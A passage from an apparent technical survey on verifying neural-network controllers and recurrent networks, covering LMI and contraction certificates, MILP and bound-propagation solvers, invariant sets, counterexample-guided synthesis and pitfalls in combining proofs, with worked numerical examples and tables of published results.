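| 40 | 2,000 | 7.80 | 8.01 | 10.26 |
| 60 | 3,000 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
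| 80 | 4,000 | out of memory | 7.73 | 9.35 |
| 100 | 5,000 | out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| 5,000 | 250,000 | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

Where the full LMI fits in memory, the new bound is at most 3% larger than the full LMI's, while the small-gain bound is 20% to 32% larger. A sparse decomposition of the full LMI gave the same bounds but ran out of memory at the same sizes. The most accurate sensitivity estimator also ran out of memory at 5,000 layers, and another took more than an hour, so the last row uses a less computationally demanding one.

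For networks with 20 neurons per layer and up to 120 layers, Wang and colleagues report running times comparable to those of the small-gain test. These times are for a single check at the final gain bound and exclude the search for that bound, which repeats the check at many values.

The reduction in LMI size depends on the shape of the network. With 50 neurons per layer, the largest LMI in the new method has 108 rows at any depth, while the full LMI has 250,008 rows at 5,000 layers. The docking controller has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, so the row count falls from 522 to 266.

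### What carries over to recurrent networks

The full LMI handled 3,000 neurons on a laptop, ten times the limit in the first table, because P covered only the machine's states and one extra filter state, and so had 21 unknowns. Each neuron added only one weight to the LMI, since a feed-forward network has no internal state to include in the storage function.

A plain recurrent network, h' = σ(Wh + Uu + b), can be put in the same form. The network part is then a single layer of n neurons whose outputs become the next state of the "machine". There are no earlier layers to condense, and P again has n(n + 1)/2 unknowns, so the new method saves nothing.

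The method would help with a recurrent network that passes a small state through many layers at each time step. For example, if a state of 20 components passes through 60 layers of 50 neurons, P has only 210 unknowns. The method removes the extra computation caused by depth within a time step, but a large state still requires more computation.

### Certified training and smaller states

Recurrent equilibrium networks avoid the semidefinite program because every choice of their free parameters gives a certified network. Revay and colleagues developed this approach because training with an LMI at every update had limited earlier methods to relatively small networks. For 1,000 states and 1,000 neurons, the free matrix X has 3,000 rows and columns and takes 72 MB, compared with 2 TB for the Newton system. Computing the weights from X takes matrix products and inversions, so computation time grows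 with the cube of the dimension instead of the sixth power. The approach doesn't help with a network that already exists.

A large certified network may still be too slow for the device that has to run it. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, shrinks the state after training and keeps the guarantee. The designer chooses a matrix V that turns a short state ĥ into a long one, Vĥ. Each step of the reduced network expands the short state, applies the original update, and projects the result back with

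(VᵀPV)⁻¹VᵀP.

Here P is the certificate from training. Expanding the reduced state preserves distances if they are measured with VᵀPV in the reduced space and P in the full space. The original update shrinks distances, and the projection never increases them because it is orthogonal with respect to P. The reduced network is therefore contracting at the same guaranteed rate, with VᵀPV as its certificate. The gain bound carries over by a similar argument, and neither result requires solving a new semidefinite program.

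This works for any V whose columns are independent, even if the new state has just one component, so the guarantee gives no information about accuracy. Shakib chooses V by an iterative search that tries to match the linear part of the original network. In the numerical examples, this reduced the state considerably with limited loss of accuracy, but there is no bound on the difference between the outputs of the original and reduced networks. A threshold proved for the reduced network therefore may not hold for the original. The number of neurons stays the same, so a solver needs as many binary variables to verify the reduced network as the original.

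### Binary variables and network sizes

The number of binary variables in a MILP grows in proportion to the width, more slowly than the number of unknowns in an LMI. Over ten steps, 64 recurrent units need up to 640 binary variables and 1,000 units need up to 10,000, or fewer if bounds fix some of them. Other ReLU layers add to the total, as does the environment model if it is piecewise linear. But a MILP solver may have to branch on every binary variable, while the unknowns in an LMI are continuous and the work grows as a fixed power of n.

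The networks in published experiments are correspondingly small:

| Work | Recurrent units | Longest horizon tested | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacoby and colleagues | one or two layers of 2 to 8 | 20 steps | exact solver queries about a one-step invariant |
| Hosseini and colleagues, several agents | two layers of 8 per agent | 9 steps | exact MILP |
| Hosseini and colleagues, one agent | one or two layers of 10 to 32 | 20 steps | exact MILP, after bound propagation |
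| Lin and Hong, ReLU and tanh | 16 to 128 | 45 steps | bound propagation with splitting |
| Lin and Hong, LSTM | 4 to 32 | 7 steps | bound propagation with splitting |

The largest case for bound propagation has 128 × 45 = 5,760 copies of hidden neurons, nine times as many as the 640 in the ten-step lunar lander query. These sizes are not directly comparable, because bound propagation can finish without determining whether the property holds. Its computation grows roughly with the cube of the hidden dimension, so running time rarely limits it at these sizes.

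### Why undecided ReLUs matter more than width

Only unstable ReLUs multiply the number of cases that a solver may have to check. A network of 1,000 units with 20 unstable ReLUs over the whole run has at most about a million activation patterns, while a network of 64 units with 40 unstable ReLUs has up to about a trillion. Even with a state of only four numbers, verification can be undecidable when the horizon has no limit.

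Networks with the same number of recurrent ReLUs can differ widely in how hard they are to verify. Hosseini and colleagues found two layers of 16 much easier to verify than a single layer of 32 on the cart-pole task, but on the pendulum task a single layer of 20 was easier than two layers of 10. These networks also learned different behaviour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of undecided ReLUs. The star-set results of Tran and colleagues avoid this problem because the number of sets ranged from one to thousands for different inputs to the same network.

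Width still has an indirect effect, because wider layers tend to leave more ReLUs undecided. Suppose a neuron's input is 0.5 at the centre of the allowed range, and each hidden value feeding it can vary by ±0.1. With four incoming weights of size 0.5, interval bounds give an uncertainty of 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the ReLU is certainly active. With 64 weights of size 0.125, the weight vector has the same Euclidean norm, but the uncertainty rises to 0.8 because interval bounds allow all 64 errors to add up, and the ReLU is undecided.

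Lin and Hong observed the effect of width when they split at most five selected neurons per input. On 30-step sequences of pen strokes, ordinary bound propagation eventually failed on all 50 inputs for every network, and splitting recovered this many proofs:

| Hidden units | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 30 |
| 32 | 24 | 19 |
| 64 | 10 | 9 |
| 128 | 4 | 3 |

Lin and Hong explain that a wider network has more undecided neurons, so five splits remove a smaller share of the error. The ReLU figures rise slightly at first, possibly because the extra capacity improves the margins between the class scores. Width mattered much less on image sequences of eight steps. Splitting recovered 24, 33, 32 and 25 proofs for the ReLU networks with 16, 32, 64 and 128 units, although the two smaller networks had slightly fewer failed proofs to recover.

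## Feeding one kind of proof into the other

Verifiers can prove less on long sequences because every step adds error and more undecided neurons. An invariant set gives a rough bound on the state at every time step, so a solver can skip most of the sequence by starting from that bound and examining only the last few steps. A solver can also improve a certificate by proving that the network stays in a region where its activations are flatter than the LMI would otherwise have to allow for.

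### A certificate shortens the solver's query

One specification for the fading unit, h' = ReLU(0.5h + u) with inputs between −1 and 1, is that the output is at most 0.1 whenever the last five inputs are at most 0. This covers every sequence of five or more inputs, so any number of inputs in that range may come before the last five.

Whatever those inputs were, the state just before the last five steps lies in the invariant interval from 0 to 2. The solver therefore unrolls the unit for five steps, allows any starting state in that interval, and searches for five inputs of at most 0 that lead to an output above 0.1. Each step at least halves the state, so the output is at most 2/32 = 0.0625. No violation exists, so this one query, with five ReLUs, proves the property for sequences of every length.

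If the specification mentioned only the last four inputs, the same query would allow an output of 2/16 = 0.125. The solver might return a starting state of 2 followed by four zeros. This is not a real run, because the unit never quite reaches 2, so the engineer has to look for an input history that leads to a similar state. Three inputs of 1 bring the state to 1.75, and four zeros then reduce it to 0.109, which shows that the four-input version is false.

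In their basic forms, neither method proves the five-input version alone. The invariant interval limits the output to 2 regardless of which inputs came last. Contraction shrinks the gap between two copies over the five steps but doesn't limit its initial size. An unrolled query covers one length at a time. Even k-induction fails for every k, because its induction step allows any starting state. The solver can pick a state so large that it is still above 0.1 at the end, and make all inputs before the last five positive. The specification then holds trivially at the earlier steps and fails at the final one.

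Contraction becomes useful once an invariant set limits how far apart two states can start. Suppose each step shrinks distances between states by a factor α, and no two states in the invariant set are more than D apart. If we reset the state k steps ago to a fixed state in the set, the current state changes by at most αᵏD. A solver can then check k steps from that one fixed state, with the threshold tightened to allow for the change. Starting from one state instead of the whole set gives narrower ranges and leaves fewer ReLUs undecided.

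The number of steps depends heavily on α. Reducing the effect of older inputs to a thousandth of D takes 10 steps if α is 0.5, 66 if α is 0.9, and 688 if α is 0.99. The fastest exact method in the lunar lander experiment took more than six minutes for step 10, so this approach suits networks in which that effect fades quickly.

The contraction bound can also demand more steps than necessary. Consider again the network

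a' = ReLU(0.5a + 2b),  b' = ReLU(0.5b + u),

where a stays between 0 and 8 and b between 0 and 2. How many inputs of at most 0 guarantee that a is at most 0.1? The distance |Δa| + 10|Δb| shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per step and is at most 8 + 20 = 28 within the box. Since 28 × 0.7ᵏ first falls below 0.1 at k = 16, contraction gives an answer of 16. A solver that starts from the whole box finds that a is at most (8 + 8k)/2ᵏ after k steps, which is 0.086 at k = 10. Nine steps would not be enough, because a long run of 1s brings the state arbitrarily close to (8, 2).

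Sensitivity bounds can also speed up a solver by limiting how much a function curves. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses feed-forward networks with a built-in sensitivity limit and derives bounds on the second and third derivatives from it. Its verifier splits the state space into boxes and has to bound a function on each one. If the function's slope is at most 1, its value within a distance of 0.01 from the centre can differ from the value at the centre by up to 0.01. If its second derivative is also at most 1, it stays within 0.00005 of its tangent there, so the verifier can often settle a box without splitting it further. The paper applies the method to six simulated systems with disturbances, including a cart-pole and a quadrotor.

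### A solver narrows what the certificate must cover

An LMI that assumes slopes between 0 and 1 can't certify the latch unit, h' = tanh(3h + u), because at a slope of 1 the gap between two trajectories would triple at every step. A better description of tanh wouldn't help, because the unit as a whole has no finite incremental gain.

However, a solver can prove that the region "h at least 0.9" is invariant for inputs of size at most 1. Inside this region, 3h + u is at least 1.7, and the slope of tanh is at most 0.126. Two copies that both start in the region therefore satisfy

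|Δh'| ≤ 0.126 |3Δh + Δu| ≤ 0.378 |Δh| + 0.126 |Δu|.

When two trajectories receive equal inputs, the gap between them shrinks to at most 0.378 times its size at each step. The incremental gain is at most 0.126/(1 − 0.378), or about 0.203. The only change to the LMI is that Δh'(0.126Δv − Δh') ≥ 0, where v = 3h + u, replaces the usual slope condition.

A smaller region, h ≥ 0.95, gives a tighter bound. It is also invariant, and every state with h ≥ 0.9 enters it within three steps. The slope there is at most 0.095, which lowers the gain bound to 0.133. Two copies that receive constant inputs close to −1 end up with an output gap of about 0.129 times the input gap, so the bound could not be much lower.

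The invariance proof has to come first, or the argument is circular. Suppose inputs may have size up to 1.5, and an engineer assumes without proof that h stays at or above 0.9. Then 3h + u is at least 1.2, the slope is at most 0.306, and the unit appears to contract by a factor of 0.918. Now suppose two copies start at 0.995. One receives −1.5 repeatedly, leaves the region at the second step and is negative after six. The other receives −1.2 and stays in the region. If both inputs then return to 0, the copies settle at −0.995 and 0.995, so no finite gain exists. The slope bound is correct inside the region, but it does not prove that the copies stay there. This is why Li and colleagues proved invariance before they tested for contraction.

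In a larger network, bound propagation gives each neuron its own range of inputs and thus its own smallest slope m and largest slope M. The constraint for neuron i becomes

(Δh'ᵢ − mΔvᵢ)(MΔvᵢ − Δh'ᵢ) ≥ 0.

If a ReLU's input is always positive in the region, both slopes are 1 and the neuron is effectively linear. If its input is always negative, both slopes are 0. Restricting the inputs to a region can help a great deal. For example, the always-zero network of Hosseini and colleagues has no finite gain over all real inputs, but its gain is zero for inputs between 0 and 1.

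*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) takes this approach with feed-forward controllers and a learned distance that varies from place to place. It divides the region into boxes and computes intervals for the controller, its derivative and the distance on each box. These intervals give bounds on the entries of the matrix in the contraction condition, and the proof must show that the condition holds for every matrix within those bounds.

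*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) mentions the Metzler majorant as one test of whether every symmetric matrix in a range is negative definite, as contraction requires. The majorant is a matrix with the largest possible value of each diagonal entry and the largest possible absolute value of each off-diagonal entry. Suppose both diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 symmetric matrix lie between −3 and −2 and the other entries lie between −1 and 1. The majorant has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2) and eigenvalues −1 and −3. Since both eigenvalues are negative, every matrix in the range is negative definite. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) moves such interval checks into training, so that the controller and the distance are learned together with their guarantee.

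An invariant set can also let a semidefinite program choose from more functions. In *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) search for a Lyapunov function V for a machine and its neural controller. Ordinarily, V must decrease in a region and its level sets must keep trajectories inside that region. If a separately proved invariant set already keeps them there, V only has to decrease. Their framework covers recurrent equilibrium networks and therefore ordinary recurrent networks.

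### A learner proposes and a solver checks

So far, someone has had to supply the set or the distance. Researchers now often let a learning algorithm propose one and a solver test it, in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. The learner trains a candidate Lyapunov function V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V is not positive or does not decrease.
2. The solver searches the whole region for a state that violates either condition.
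3. If no such state exists, V is a proof of stability. Otherwise, the learner adds the state to its samples and trains again.

In the earlier example, replacing the failed distance |Δa| + |Δb| with |Δa| + 10|Δb| was one round of such a loop, done by hand. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) used SMT solvers to confirm neural Lyapunov functions or return counterexamples. The neural certificates Abate describes come from this kind of loop.

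Calling an exact solver in every round is slow. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) instead use gradient search to find counterexamples during training. Gradient search is fast but can miss violations, so they verify the result afterwards with α,β-CROWN. On a cart-pole model another group had trained, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and a mixed-integer verifier took 448. On their own controllers with access to the full state, α,β-CROWN took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor.

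Yang and colleagues also certify larger regions than earlier methods did. In one of their examples, each step multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9, so every trajectory that starts in the square with corners at (±1, ±1) stays there and converges to zero. With V equal to the squared distance from the origin, earlier methods could certify only the largest circle that fits inside the square, which covers 79% of its area. Yang and colleagues certify the whole square because they check that each next state stays in the square, instead of requiring a complete level set of V to fit inside it.

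#### Exact checks of deep ReLU Lyapunov functions

A verifier that bounds V and the system's dynamics together must handle the nonlinearity of both. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) handles them separately. V is a ReLU network, so it divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear plus a constant on each one. To check that V is positive, the program only needs to evaluate it at the regions' corners. To check that V decreases along a continuous-time system ẋ = f(x), the program multiplies V's gradient, which is constant on each region, by f(x) and bounds the product, in which only f is nonlinear.

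The program lists all the regions, tests them in parallel and returns a counterexample from each one that fails. One early candidate with eight neurons produced 16 regions and failed in ten of them, so a single check gave the learner ten new samples. These are some of the results for the whole loop, averaged over successful runs:

| System | State variables | Neurons per layer of V | Regions | Time |
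|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 8, 8 | 37 | 11 seconds |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 24, 24 | 10,868 | 43 seconds |
| Robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | 3,010 | 3,194 seconds |
| Epidemic model | 10 | 8, 8, 8 | 107 | 77 seconds |

The robot arm has fewer than a third as many regions as the Lorenz system but took 74 times as long. Its controller has four layers of 64 tanh neurons, which are part of f. So the number of regions alone doesn't predict the running time, and treating V exactly doesn't make the controller any easier to handle.

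A competing method that uses α,β-CROWN took 595 seconds on the pendulum and 425 on the Lorenz system. Those runs used different networks and also included finding the region to certify, so the times aren't directly comparable. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

#### The gap around the equilibrium

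Most of these checks leave out a small area around the equilibrium, where V and its rate of decrease both approach zero. For the fading unit with zero input, V = h² falls by 0.75h² at each step, so at h = 10⁻⁶ the decrease is less than 10⁻¹², which numerical error can easily hide. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states whose components are all smaller than 10⁻⁶ in size. Two SMT-based tools in their comparison exclude radii of about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². These numerical checks show that trajectories approach the equilibrium, but they don't show what happens inside the excluded area.

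In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) use an SMT solver to check a neural Lyapunov function away from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, they approximate the system by a linear one and complete the stability proof with a quadratic function and semidefinite programming.

The one-variable system ẋ = −x + x² shows how the quadratic part works. Its linear approximation is ẋ = −x, for which Q = x² is a Lyapunov function. In the full system, Q changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x), so it still decreases for any nonzero x between −1 and 1. The solver can therefore skip any interval inside this range.

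The two proofs can be combined only if the excluded area lies inside a level set of the quadratic function and that function decreases throughout the level set. The neural function then guarantees that a trajectory reaches the excluded area, and the quadratic function guarantees that it converges from there.

#### A language model as the learner

In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), the learner is a language model that writes V and, where needed, the controller as formulas, rather than a neural network that represents V. SMT solvers check the resulting conditions, and an agent tries to use Lean, a proof assistant with exact mathematics, to prove any that the solvers leave unresolved. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the language model. The system verified 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 60% when it had one attempt per problem and no feedback.

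One of their examples shows why a second kind of checker helps. A safety proof had four conditions, and SMT solvers established three. The fourth contained a cosine and had no bounds on the state. Two solvers don't support cosines, another needs finite bounds, and the only suitable one timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then proved the condition in Lean on its third attempt. SMT solvers alone would have left 22 of the 81 successful certificates unproved.

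### Few results involve memory

Published combinations of this kind for recurrent networks are hard to find. Most of the solver-checked examples concern controllers that see the full state and therefore need no memory:

| Work | Controller | Memory | How the proof works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, full state | feed-forward | none | α,β-CROWN |
| Yang and colleagues, measurements only | feed-forward, with a neural observer | the observer's estimate | α,β-CROWN |
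| Yarbrough and colleagues | none or feed-forward | none | exact regions, then bounds on the dynamics |
| Hu and colleagues | feed-forward | none | SMT, with an SDP near the equilibrium |
| Wei and colleagues | feed-forward | none | splitting with derivative bounds |
| Cao and colleagues | none or a formula | none | SMT and Lean |
| Detailleur and colleagues | recurrent equilibrium network | hidden state | SDP |

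The second row comes closest to a solver-checked proof for a recurrent network. The controller receives only measurements, and an observer updates its estimate of the state from the previous estimate and the current measurement. The controller and observer networks are both feed-forward, but together with the stored estimate they form a recurrent controller. The Lyapunov function depends on the true state and the error in the estimate, which doubles the number of variables the verifier must cover.

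Verification took 94 seconds for a pendulum whose controller sees only the angle. It took 8.9 hours for a quadrotor system that has eight variables in total and measures distances along six lidar rays. Yang and colleagues assume that only the initial state is uncertain, so the proofs don't cover noisy measurements. They also acknowledge that these systems are still moderate in size.

*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) made this kind of problem a benchmark. The benchmark included a quadrotor model with a neural observer and allowed verifiers 200 seconds per query on randomly chosen parts of the region. The Lyapunov benchmark LSNC-ReLU in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses only ReLU networks, one of which approximates the quadrotor's motion, and none of them is recurrent.

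Control theorists have gone further with recurrent controllers, but mostly with certificates alone. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (2025) uses semidefinite programs to enlarge the region from which the closed loop provably converges for recurrent equilibrium networks. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) outlines a two-stage method for recurrent controllers that receive only measurements. Training first penalises sampled states where a Lyapunov function fails to decrease, and an LMI then provides the guarantee. This resembles the learner's half of the learner-solver loop, with an LMI in place of the solver.

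### When a combined proof is sound

Two correct proofs can give a false conclusion if they rest on different assumptions. The invariant interval from 0 to 2 assumes that every input to the fading unit has size at most 1. If earlier inputs could be as large as 2, the inputs 2, 2, 2 followed by five zeros would give 3.5/32 = 0.109, and the specification "at most 0.1" would fail. The solver would not detect this, because its query contains only the last five inputs. The certificate's input set must therefore include every input that the specification allows, even at steps outside the solver's query.

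Both proofs must also use the same distance. In the two-neuron example, the contraction factor of 0.7 applies to |Δa| + 10|Δb|, which can be as large as 28 in the invariant box. Using the unweighted distance, which is at most 10, would wrongly give 13 steps instead of 16. Similarly, if an LMI provides an ellipsoid but the solver accepts only boxes, the box must contain the whole ellipsoid. A box drawn inside it would omit possible starting states, so the solver could miss a violation.

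An error of one time step can be just as harmful. For the summing unit with inputs between −3 and 3, the invariant limits the memory at the *start* of step t to 3(t − 1). At step 5 this limit is 12, but the output after that step can be 15. If the solver used the invariant as a limit on the output, it would falsely conclude that the output never exceeds 12 in five steps.

Numerical error can invalidate the certificate. Suppose a numerical program returns the interval from 0 to 1.999999 for the fading unit. This interval isn't invariant, because a state of 1.999999 and an input of 1 lead to 1.9999995, which is outside it. Raising the upper end to 2.01 solves the problem. One step from any state in the wider interval leads to at most 2.005, and five further inputs of at most 0 reduce 2.01 to less than 0.063, so the specification still holds. Similarly, the latch unit's largest slope is about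 0.12501, so rounding it down to 0.125 would make the slope condition false, while 0.126 is safe.

The engineer should generally leave a margin, round the certificate to exact fractions and check those fractions. The final check must use exact arithmetic or account for rounding. Cao and colleagues point out that an SMT solver with a tolerance can return "δ-sat", meaning a slightly weakened query has a solution. This result leaves the original claim undecided, whereas "unsat" proves it.

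A small tolerance in the query also changes what the proof establishes. In one of their code examples, Li and colleagues ask the verifier to show that

V(next state) − V(state) + 0.1 V(state) < 10⁻⁶.

This guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵, not that the state converges to the equilibrium, because the tolerance acts like a constant disturbance and the invariant-set rule for disturbances applies. That may be enough in practice, but the specification should then require convergence to a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium instead of exact convergence.

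When a proof is split into pieces, the pieces together must cover the whole region. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier verifier had skipped parts of the region for an aircraft model with six state variables, and that verification failed with the corrected code.

Borders between pieces need attention as well. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that V only has to decrease in the interior of each region, because a smooth flow can't circle forever along the borders. With three or more state variables, it can. Suppose V equals x₃ just below the plane x₃ = 1 and 2x₃ − 1 just above it. Let x₁ and x₂ rotate around zero at a constant rate while x₃ falls at the rate

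(x₃ − 1)² + (x₁² + x₂² − 0.25)².

V decreases everywhere off the plane, but a trajectory that starts on the circle of radius 0.5 in the plane stays on it forever. The program itself appears to avoid this error, because its linear programs also cover the borders of each region.

Replacing part of the system with an approximation raises a similar issue. The 2026 competition benchmark uses a ReLU approximation of a quadrotor, so a proof applies to the quadrotor itself only if the query also allows for the approximation error. Detailleur and colleagues replace smooth activations with similar functions that fit their semidefinite program, and their guarantee holds for a controller that actually uses those functions.

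Contraction can help transfer a proof from exact arithmetic to the rounded arithmetic of a real computer. If rounding changes the fading unit's state by at most e per step, the rounded and exact runs differ by at most e + e/2 + e/4 + … = 2e. With e = 10⁻⁶, the solver's bound of 0.0625 becomes 0.062502 for the running program, at every sequence length. The summing unit lacks this protection because its rounding errors can keep adding up.
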